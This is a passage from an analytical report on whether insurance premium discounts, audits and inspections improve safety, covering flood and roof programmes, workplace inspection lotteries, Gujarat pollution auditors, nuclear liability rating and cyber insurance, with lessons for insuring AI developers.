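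Like Delaware's workplace programme, the flood programme funds its discounts by charging higher full premiums, which FEMA sets so that each state's total still covers the expected cost. In a simplified example, suppose discounts averaging 15% apply to 70% of premium. Full premiums then have to rise by 11.7% to cover the discounts, so policyholders in communities with discounts pay only about 5% less than they would if there were no discounts, and everyone else pays 11.7% more. The discount is worth less to each town as more towns join.

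A critic quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2023) said that around 70% of insured homes were in these communities and that increasingly generous discounts had cancelled out rate increases. GAO's narrower criticism concerns the link between each discount and the reduction in risk. GAO recommended counting only activities that reduce flood risk. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and FEMA expected to begin introducing a redesigned system by December 2027.

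### Whether discounts lead owners to install protection

A discount on one year's premium is usually small compared with the cost of altering a building. The hypothetical $5 million building described earlier has a manual premium of $15,000. Suppose fire accounts for 60% of its expected losses and sprinklers reduce fire losses by one-half to two-thirds. Total expected losses would fall by 30% to 40%, and at a loss ratio of 70% the insurer could justify a credit of 21% to 28%, or $3,150 to $4,200 a year. If installing sprinklers cost $100,000, the credit would take at least 23 years to cover it.

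Building codes often give owners a stronger reason to install sprinklers than the premium credit does, because the codes require sprinklers in many new commercial buildings. Owners who install them only to comply with the law receive the credit for something they would have done anyway.

In Alabama, a grant can determine whether the insurance discount covers an owner's cost for a stronger roof within five years. Replacing a roof to the FORTIFIED standard costs about $13,000 on average in the state's grant programme, which pays up to $10,000. The average premium for conventional houses in the Sally study was $2,135. Even if all of that were for wind, the 35% discount would save only $747 a year, or about $3,700 over the first five years, before the discount falls to 20%. That would cover the $3,000 a typical grant recipient has to pay, but not the full $13,000. For an owner whose roof needs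 replacing anyway, the only added cost is the difference in price between a FORTIFIED roof and a conventional one. The Alabama researchers also cite a study finding that buyers pay 7% more for FORTIFIED houses, which may be worth more to an owner than the discount.

Adoption was slow while discounts were the main incentive. The discounts took effect in 2009, but only 333 houses had a designation in 2014, according to a count by Powell (2025), who directs the centre that carried out the Sally study. The number rose to 1,372 in 2015, 2,847 in 2016, when the state issued its first grants, and 52,805 in 2024. The increase began before the grants, and local building codes were changing over the same period, so grants alone do not explain it.

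Grants paid for fewer than a fifth of Alabama's FORTIFIED houses. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025) credits a combination of discounts, tax credits, policy endorsements and grants with stimulating the private market. Discounts can persuade owners to hire qualified roofers only where there are some nearby. The document also credits the grants with creating enough demand for contractors and evaluators to learn the system.

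Florida's experience also suggests that discounts alone are not enough. Claims Journal's *Premiums Will Skyrocket by 2035, and Discounts Not Enough for Wind Mitigation* (2026) describes a study of more than 20 years of data from Citizens. The study found that rising premiums can lead more owners to protect their houses, but only alongside policies that help owners with low incomes or little wealth pay for the work. A larger discount does not solve this problem, because owners have to pay the roofer first and receive the savings over many years.

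Florida has spent more than $300 million on wind-protection grants in recent years. Speakers at a state insurance conference in 2026 said the grants were not reaching enough of the properties where they would do the most good, and that too many homeowners and builders still saw no return from stronger construction (Insurance Journal, *Florida Needs Much More Wind Mitigation Efforts. Researchers Have Some Bold Ideas*, 2026).

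## Experiments on inspections and auditors

Choosing which workplaces to inspect by lottery can remove the hidden differences between firms that matching leaves behind, because the chosen workplaces should on average be no safer beforehand than the others. None of the experiments below involved a premium credit, but they tested whether checking a workplace makes it safer and whether the inspector or auditor reports honestly, and a credit depends on both.

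### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 controls that the agency could have picked but did not. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each control was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart, had gone two years without an inspection, and was the closest available match in number of employees.

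The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make employers keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer.

Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the controls and the cost of claims fell by 26%, so the average cost per injury must have fallen by roughly 18%. The reduction in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) put the firms' average claim costs at $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. He also gave a figure of $98,000 to $197,000 that includes indirect costs such as lost production. That figure relies on a survey in which business executives estimated their own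 indirect costs.

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or closed firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the control firms. Employment grew 2.7% more at inspected firms, payroll 0.5% more and sales 0.2% more, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimate for sales is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.4% to +8.8%, so a moderate loss of sales remains possible.

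Although Cal/OSHA picked workplaces at random, the study is not quite a randomised trial. A Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence as "moderate" because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names. They instead built a control group from uninspected firms, which might include some that the agency had picked but its inspectors had skipped. The two groups did have similar injury trends before the inspections.

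### A larger federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied a lottery that the federal agency OSHA used to pick workplaces for inspection, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been picked. The study covered 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010 in a programme aimed at sites with two to four times the average injury rate. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, being picked reduced injuries with days away from work by 3% over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it picked, so the reduction per inspected workplace was 4%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

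The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 9% of serious injuries over the next five years. One reason the first estimate is lower is that OSHA also inspected 24% of the lottery's losers within three years, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing the 3% effect by the gap in inspection rates (80% − 24%) roughly corrects for this and raises the estimate to about 5%. The longer period may explain some of the remaining difference. An insurer budgeting for its own visits would do better to assume 4%, since that figure follows an analysis plan that the researchers registered in advance.

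Even a 4% drop in injuries could be enough to pay for a visit. If costs fell in line with injuries, the insurer would save $2,800 a year on the hypothetical employer with $70,000 a year in expected insured losses. A federal inspection cost about $3,400, so the insurer would recover that in around 15 months if it gave no premium credit.

Insurers could also choose which workplaces to visit better than OSHA did. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

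### Visits without the power to punish

Cal/OSHA's inspectors could impose penalties and order an employer to fix a hazard. An insurer's engineer can recommend the same repair, and the insurer can withhold a credit or decline to renew the policy, but the employer can then look for another insurer. Levine notes that firms may have improved because they had to correct a violation, learned something useful from the inspector, or thought more about safety after the visit. The lottery cannot separate these explanations, and the study did not cover voluntary consultations.

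*DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley 2025) tracked compensation claims in the year after a visit of either kind, adjusting for the firm's size and earlier claims. The table gives five-year averages, with one column for fixed workplaces such as factories and offices and another for industries such as construction and transport.

| Contact with the state agency | Change in claims rate, fixed workplaces | Change in claims rate, other workplaces |
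|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| Inspection, no citation | −15.5% | −4.6% |
| Inspection with citation | −24.7% | −8.3% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed workplaces, claims fell about as much after a consultation as after the average inspection (−21.8%). This suggests advice alone can help, but employers usually request consultations, and those who do may already be trying to improve. The citation figures have a similar weakness, because inspectors cite workplaces that have more to fix. The results for construction and transport are based on few consultations, only 42 in the latest year.

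The best evidence on an insurer's own visits comes from Ohio, where a state-run insurer covers about two-thirds of workers and sends safety consultants to employers that ask for them. *The Impact of a State-Based Workers' Compensation Insurer's Risk Control Services* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2022) studied 4,606 visited employers and matched most of them with similar unvisited ones. Claim costs per worker fell 14% more at the visited employers over the next two years. The total number of claims did not fall, and neither did the number of lost-time claims in this comparison.

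Employers tended to request a visit after a bad few months, so their costs would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out the six months around the first visit and matching employers on whether they had just had an expensive claim, but they could not match on motivation. If the 14% is right, the visits saved $12.1 million in claims and cost $1.2 million in consultants' time. Additional visits, up to the fourth, were associated with further savings, but it is hard to make that many visits to customers who change insurers every year or two.

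Ohio's insurer has no competitors and rarely uses these visits to set premiums, so employers risk little by showing a consultant their most dangerous machine. They would have more reason to hide it from an auditor who decides whether they get a premium credit.

Research on other insurers' inspections is scarce. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covers only government inspections, because the researchers asked German accident insurers for reports on theirs and received none, for data protection reasons. In the 12 studies they pooled, the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces, but the results varied so much that the average means little. The researchers also report that high penalties make enforcement more effective but low ones do not, which matters here because losing a 5% credit is closer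 to a low penalty.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike inspectors from a safety agency, private auditors often depend for their income on the firms they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which about half of 473 plants were randomly assigned to a different audit system and the rest stayed under the old rules.

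| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

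Some auditors had previously sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees, although measuring emissions properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At such prices, many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

To find out how often auditors lied, the researchers sent engineers to repeat measurements at plants under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

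The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of that gap reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11.

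The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator's penalties explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator closed plants, cut off their power or threatened to close them in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

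### Why no single reform gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers would have had too few in each group to test the parts separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a lenient auditor would attract more customers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

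There are hints that two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks, each made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump. When engineers began rechecking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a plant rechecked also became more accurate, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

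Gujarat's old rules already required rotation, limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Lying was widespread anyway. Rotation ends a long relationship, but the plant still picks the next auditor and can look for a lenient one. In complex businesses, each new auditor also needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, which would suit AI developers too.

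Research on credit ratings offers more evidence that conflicts of interest affect assessments. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In another study, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than colleagues who dealt with the business side. An insurer could similarly keep its auditors separate from the underwriters who have to win customers.

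The evidence for surprise visits is weaker than one might expect. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned Danish hospitals to accreditation visits with or without notice. According to PSNet, an American patient-safety site, the two groups did equally well on the performance indicators. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* notes that the trial did not examine safety culture, and that Australia has since made short-notice visits compulsory for its hospitals. Surprise probably matters most for things that a firm can change overnight, such as whether a plant's pollution filters are running, and less for things that take longer to change, such as nurses' training.

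### Designing a premium audit

False passes directly reduce the credit that an insurer can afford. In Gujarat's old system, about 56% of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors passed about 85%, so only two-thirds of the passes were genuine. Suppose a genuine pass justifies a 10% credit and a false one justifies nothing. The average pass is then worth 6.6%. Under the new system, about 92% of passes were genuine, which would support a credit of 9.2%. (Both figures assume that auditors never failed a plant that should have passed.)

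Someone other than the firm should choose the auditor, and the fee should cover the cost of the work. Delaware partly follows this model because the state picks inspectors, but it also lets insurers use their own, which weakens the arrangement. An insurer that wants to keep a customer may prefer a lenient inspection, but it can also gain from a strict one. Florida's Citizens, for example, collected more premium whenever its reinspections found a feature missing. An AI insurer that also evaluates its customers' systems faces both incentives. A common fund, financed by a levy on every policy, could pay independent auditors a fixed fee whatever they find.

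The right number of rechecks depends on the penalty for a false pass. Take the earlier employer that comes out $1,000 a year ahead by installing machine guards for a $6,000 credit. If a lenient auditor would pass it without the guards, it could collect the $6,000 and spend nothing. With q as the chance of a recheck and F as a penalty on top of losing the credit, cheating does not pay when

6,000 − q × (6,000 + F) < 1,000

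At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, F has to exceed $19,000, more than three times the credit. If the insurer rechecks half of its customers, an F above $4,000 is enough. If customers only lose the credit, the insurer has to recheck more than 83% of them, which is nearly the same as doing every audit twice. Insurers that only withdraw undeserved credits are therefore likely to keep finding them.

Auditors also need a reason to be honest. Gujarat's bonus scheme gave them one by rechecking only a small sample of readings, because an auditor's accuracy on that sample determined its fee for all of its audits. An auditor that fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per plant, a third of the top fee. The engineers who did the rechecks came from colleges that could not audit these plants, so they could not win customers by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues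 warn that the engineers might still start colluding with the auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could sample the same chimney, typically about ten days later, and compare the two readings. A recheck of an AI developer would need an equally repeatable measurement, such as running the same safety test on the same version of a model. Two auditors who interview staff about the company's safety culture could honestly disagree, and the insurer would not know whether either had been too lenient.

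## Nuclear liability insurers' performance-based premiums

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, requires their owners to insure against accidents that harm the public. Such accidents almost never happen. After the best-known one, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over 24 years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Policies now cover up to $500 million per site, and a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, a single $500 million loss would equal about 450 years of the site's premiums. A plant's own claims record is therefore almost useless for setting its premium.

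American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of property and liability insurers, is the only pool that writes nuclear liability cover. It still charges well-run plants less than badly run ones, because part of each premium depends on how the plant performs.

### What goes into the premium

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists six characteristics that American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) reviews: the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, since a large reactor near a city could do more damage. Operating history includes releases into the environment, the plant's record with regulators and abnormal events. ANI compares each reactor's history with that of all the reactors it insures and applies a credit or a charge. Its underwriters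 rely mainly on judgment because they have so few losses to calculate from.

Nuclear liability insurers use a plant's operating history to adjust premiums, much as workers' compensation insurers use schedule rating. Their premiums therefore depend partly on the operator's conduct, unlike the government's indemnity fees under the Price-Anderson Act.

### The Engineering Rating Factor

ANI introduced its Engineering Rating Factor in 1981. Slides from 2004 describe it as a number between 0.8 and 1.3 that multiplies a plant's premium. ANI calculated it from twelve measures, using three years of data with weights of 50%, 33% and 17%. The factor was premium-neutral.

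The average premium was then about $725,000, so a plant with the best possible factor would have paid $580,000 and one with the worst $942,500. ANI sets aside about 75% of premiums to pay claims. Ten years later, it refunds part of that reserve, depending on the whole industry's claims. Operators got back 58.6% of the premiums they had paid in 2004, according to figures from Arceneaux and colleagues. If each operator's refund was proportional to its premium, the refunds reduced the reward for good performance.

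| Factor | Premium in 2004 | Refund ten years later | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $580,000 | $340,000 | $240,000 |
| 1.0 | $725,000 | $425,000 | $300,000 |
| 1.3 | $942,500 | $552,000 | $390,000 |

The gap between the best-rated and worst-rated plants shrinks from $362,500 to about $150,000, although the worst-rated plant also goes without the extra money for ten years while the insurers keep the investment income. The refund itself gives an operator little reason to prevent claims, because an operator that pays 2% of the industry's premiums would get back about two cents of each dollar in claims it prevented.

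ANI was still using the factor in 2022, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Groundwater at TVA Nuclear Plants* (2022). TVA, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federally owned utility with three nuclear plants. Its inspector general, like the slides, describes a factor that redistributes premium according to risk and that ANI calculates every year from the latest three years of data. The limits and weights may have changed since 2004.

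Using three years of data spreads out the cost of a bad year. Suppose an otherwise average plant has one year that would by itself put its factor at 1.3, and the latest year gets the 50% weight. The plant's factor would be 1.15 in the first year, about 1.10 in the second and about 1.05 in the third. This would add a total of $217,500 to its premiums before refunds, even if the plant fixed the problem immediately.

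### Counting precursors instead of losses

The factor can work without claims because plants have many small failures that harm nobody, such as scrams, which are unplanned reactor shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Terrible Thirteen* notes that scrams can cause complications and even trigger serious accidents. An insurer can therefore count them as precursors when serious losses are too rare to indicate a plant's risk.

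Even precursor counts at a single plant depend partly on luck. Suppose that scrams happen at random and that one plant averages one a year and another two. Over three years, the expected counts are three and six, but the better plant has an 8% chance of six or more and the worse plant has a 15% chance of three or fewer. Combining a dozen measures makes misleading results like these less likely, provided that the measures do not all reflect the same few events.

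An insurer also needs plants to report their failures in the same way. American plants send monthly operating data to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to inspect its own plants. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped to write, describes how INPO uses such data. When main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) they caused rose from about two a year to five, INPO began sending teams to review plants' generators. After scrams increased in 2024, INPO traced the equipment failures behind them to four systems. Insurers of AI developers would need similarly consistent reports to compare incidents between developers.

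Charging for precursors may also change how people respond to them. A scram can be the safest response to a fault, but an operator who expects to pay for each scram has a reason to hesitate. An insurer could reduce this risk by charging for the fault that made the shutdown necessary rather than for the decision to shut down.

### Two recommendations that TVA left open

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has its own engineers inspect plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they collect information for rating and recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe. If ANI considers a recommendation serious enough, it counts against the plant in the Engineering Rating Factor.

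In 2015, ANI recommended that TVA's Sequoyah plant start monitoring its tell-tale drains, which show whether the pool that holds spent fuel is leaking. In 2021, ANI found that the plant had made no progress. A TVA insurance employee told the inspector general that a recommendation of this kind generally adds $40,000 to $90,000 a year to premiums. That is 3% to 6% of $1.5 million, the average premium in 2019 for a site with two reactors, like Sequoyah.

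ANI also recommended in 2015 that TVA's Watts Bar plant establish a programme for inspecting the inside of its refuelling water tanks. The recommendation counted against the plant in 2020 but not in 2022, a change TVA's insurance staff attributed to closer engagement with ANI and additional responses to its concerns. The plant had avoided the surcharge, at least for a while, without carrying out the recommendation, since it did not expect to inspect the tanks until after 2025.

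The inspector general concluded that the two recommendations had probably affected TVA's premiums. After the inspector general raised the matter, TVA said it had taken immediate action at Sequoyah and would make a final decision on the tanks at Watts Bar. An internal review seems to have achieved more in a few months than the surcharge had in years. But the review focused on unresolved problems, so it could not show how often a surcharge had prompted a repair. TVA had already dealt with 89 of the 120 groundwater issues and recommendations in the review, and nearly all the others were on schedule.

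The surcharge may have been less than the cost of the work. It may also have had little influence on the plant staff who handled the drains, since TVA's corporate insurance staff handled the premium. The same could happen at an AI developer if the finance department paid the premium and the research teams decided how to test the models.

### Peer inspections and the property insurer

Owners also have to insure the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site, enough to stabilise and clean up a reactor after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual, provides it. NEIL bases its premiums partly on INPO's inspections.

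The industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, an INPO team of about 20 spends two weeks preparing and analysing each plant's data, then two weeks at the site. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team examines maintenance, training and safety culture, and watches operators handle simulated emergencies.

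INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. When the commission reported, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s, and that grade triggers a shutdown. At a private meeting once a year, INPO's president reveals every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives, and an executive whose site received a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. NEIL may view the grades at INPO's office but does not get copies. It charges sites with top grades less than those with lower ones.

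INPO's inspectors have better incentives than the auditors in Gujarat, whose fees came from the plants they audited. Each utility contributes to INPO's budget according to the number of reactors it owns, and its employees cannot serve as peer inspectors at its own plants. The other utilities also have money at stake, because if an accident causes more than $500 million in damage to the public, every operator in the country can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, however carefully it runs its own plants.

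Peer inspectors may still go easy on a plant whose staff could inspect theirs next year. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes faulted INPO for a lack of rigour and asked whether industry funding compromises it. Keeping the grades secret probably makes plants more open with INPO, but it also prevents outside researchers from testing whether the grades predict accidents or whether NEIL's discounts are the right size.

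NEIL's greatest power over a plant is its ability to refuse cover. It requires operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO when the commission reported. A utility that lost NEIL's cover would have no other insurer. NEIL resembles the kind of specialist mutual that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends for AI.

INPO may be harder to copy in other industries. The commission noted that nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new locations with new technology and may not want competitors to see it. Frontier AI developers face both problems, because their models change every few months and their methods are trade secrets.

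### Did the premiums make plants safer?

ANI has shown that an insurer can adjust premiums for conduct for decades with very few claims to calculate from. It had advantages that most insurers lack, including compulsory cover, no rival pool and a few dozen similar sites that already reported to regulators. Its record does not show whether adjusting premiums prevented accidents.

American plants became safer. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports that the plants significantly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. But INPO began work just before ANI introduced its factor, and federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. All three influences applied to plants across the country, so researchers have no similar plants without the premium incentive for comparison. *The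 Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by NEI, the industry's policy organisation, attributes the improvement to factors including the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and INPO, but does not list insurers among them.

Liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers had covered nuclear plants since 1957, and a timeline from American Nuclear Insurers shows that the pool already had its present name at the time of the accident. The accident is not evidence against the Engineering Rating Factor, which came two years later, but it does suggest that insurance alone is not enough to make a dangerous industry safe.

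The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had serious problems even after ANI introduced the factor. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety failures, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. If the factor had the same limits then as in 2004, it could have raised the plant's liability premium by at most 30%.

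The $362,500 difference between the best and worst premiums in 2004 was very little money for a nuclear plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, or $362,500 in about ten hours. A scram that stops the reactor for a day costs its owner more than twice that difference, so owners would have had a strong reason to prevent scrams even if no insurer had counted them.

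When ANI adds a measure to the formula, it could test the factor's effect by checking whether plants then improve more on that measure than on similar measures that don't affect premiums. If they did, and neither the NRC nor INPO had started pressing for the same improvement, the premium would be a likely cause.

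## What cyber and AI insurers check and charge for

Cyber insurance pays for costs such as lawsuits over stolen customer data and recovery from ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Cyber insurers have a harder job than nuclear insurers, who compare a few dozen similar plants that change slowly. Their customers' software changes constantly and attackers keep looking for new ways into it, which also makes the job closer to insuring an AI developer. A precaution that stopped last year's attacks may fail against this year's, so claims records go out of date quickly.

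The American cyber insurance market grew out of a law California passed in 2002 requiring companies to report thefts of residents' personal data. People who learned of a theft sued, and insurers began selling cover for the legal bills. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

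The US government hoped the cyber insurance market would also make computers safer, with insurers learning from claims which controls worked and giving discounts to companies that adopted them. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to help the market grow.

### Questionnaires, scans and required controls

Cyber insurers traditionally begin by asking a company, in a long questionnaire, whether it encrypts its data, patches its software regularly and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A truthful "yes" can still mislead because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, a company may encrypt its data badly or forget to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that customers often answer incorrectly, sometimes on purpose.

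Many insurers now also scan an applicant's systems from the outside, which takes minutes. A scan can find an unpatched web server, but it can't show whether anyone has tested the backups. Some insurers fill part of this gap by partnering with cloud companies, which host customers' systems and can see how those systems are configured. Insurers still examine large applicants with complicated risks more closely.

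Insurers have also agreed on some minimum requirements, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an intrusion. Once an insurer requires a control from every customer, it can no longer reward some customers for having it or compare their claims with those of customers who don't.

Cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for security beyond the minimum, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. At the 70% loss ratio used earlier, a 25% credit is fair only if the extra controls cut expected claims by more than a third. The size of the discount shows what insurers will offer to win a careful customer and doesn't measure how much the controls reduce claims.

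Even a fair discount may add little to a company's existing reasons to buy a security control. Among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28% of the losses in an average breach. If a control reduces insured and uninsured losses by the same proportion, it saves the company $72 for every $28 it saves the insurer. A discount that passes on part of the insurer's $28 may not persuade a company that wouldn't buy the control to save $72.

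### What the claims can show about security

An insurer could test a control by comparing the claims of customers that report having it with the claims of those that don't. Inaccurate reports would distort the comparison. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and multi-factor authentication halves the yearly chance of a claim from 4% to 2%. 400 customers use it properly, but another 200 wrongly say they do.

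| Answer on the questionnaire | Customers | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it is true | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Yes, but it is false | 200 | 8 | 4.0% |
| All who answer yes | 600 | 16 | 2.7% |
| No | 400 | 16 | 4.0% |

The insurer sees a reduction of a third instead of a half, so it would set the credit too low for customers that earned it and too high for those that didn't. Selection would bias the estimated reduction upward, because companies that use multi-factor authentication properly probably also patch their software and train their staff, and the insurer could credit one control with the benefits of several.

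Figures on breached companies alone are even less informative. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. To tell whether access controls help, an insurer also needs to know what percentage of the companies without a breach lacked them. If that figure is also 97%, the controls made no difference.

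Data on whole insurers are easier to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* ranks the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. The paper attributes this partly to better selection of customers, required controls and safety advice. It notes that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that combine insurance with such advice, also report low loss ratios.

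This evidence is weaker than it looks because ranking insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap between the best and worst quarters, even if all 20 are equally good at preventing losses. Each quarter of the ranking has only five insurers, so a few large claims can put an insurer in the worst one, and a year with more large claims will widen the gap by chance. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. The case for prevention would be stronger if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios every year and also had fewer claims per customer than other insurers with customers of similar size.

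The report also cites a survey of German businesses in which the cyber losses of insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurance may have helped, but insurers turn away badly protected applicants, and companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously. Unlike insurance tied to machine guards or sprinklers, cyber insurance can also encourage the attacks it covers, because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer can pay the ransom.

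### Did cyber insurance fail?

Schwarcz and Wolff think the hopes of 2012 went almost entirely unmet. In their account, cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but does little to strengthen their security. Many incidents go unreported, and insurers may avoid collecting details that plaintiffs could use against their customers. Proper technical assessments are expensive, so most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Companies therefore conclude that better security will not lower their premiums.

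Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurance. Loss data are scarce and soon outdated. Few insurers have the expertise to judge an AI system, and those competing for a fast-growing market will not want to pay for it. AI risks are also spread across several kinds of policy, so insurers have fewer chances to build expertise in one place. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests.

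*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the most direct reply. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), answers that continuous scanning has begun to solve the information problem, and that the agreement on multi-factor authentication shows insurers can find precautions that stay useful. He also argues that AI is easier to test than earlier technologies, because an insurer can pay people to attack a live AI system (red teaming) at little cost, whereas nobody can test a working nuclear reactor by trying to melt it down.

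Trout's best evidence is about insurers requiring safety practices rather than giving premium credits for them. Insurers did get companies to adopt multi-factor authentication, but late. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, on which he is the lead author, concedes that competition left underwriters too weak to insist on it before ransomware attacks surged, and suggests that earlier minimum standards might have made the surge less severe.

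He also defends crude pricing, because premiums based on size and sector keep cyber insurance profitable overall and discourage reckless expansion. But these premiums, like the nuclear indemnity fees, do not reward care, so by defending them he concedes much of Schwarcz and Wolff's point about credits.

The two sides describe cyber prices differently, but both could be right. An insurer can set a base price from revenue and industry, then take up to 25% off for good security. The discount's influence depends on how many customers get it, how large it usually is and whether a rival would have matched the price anyway.

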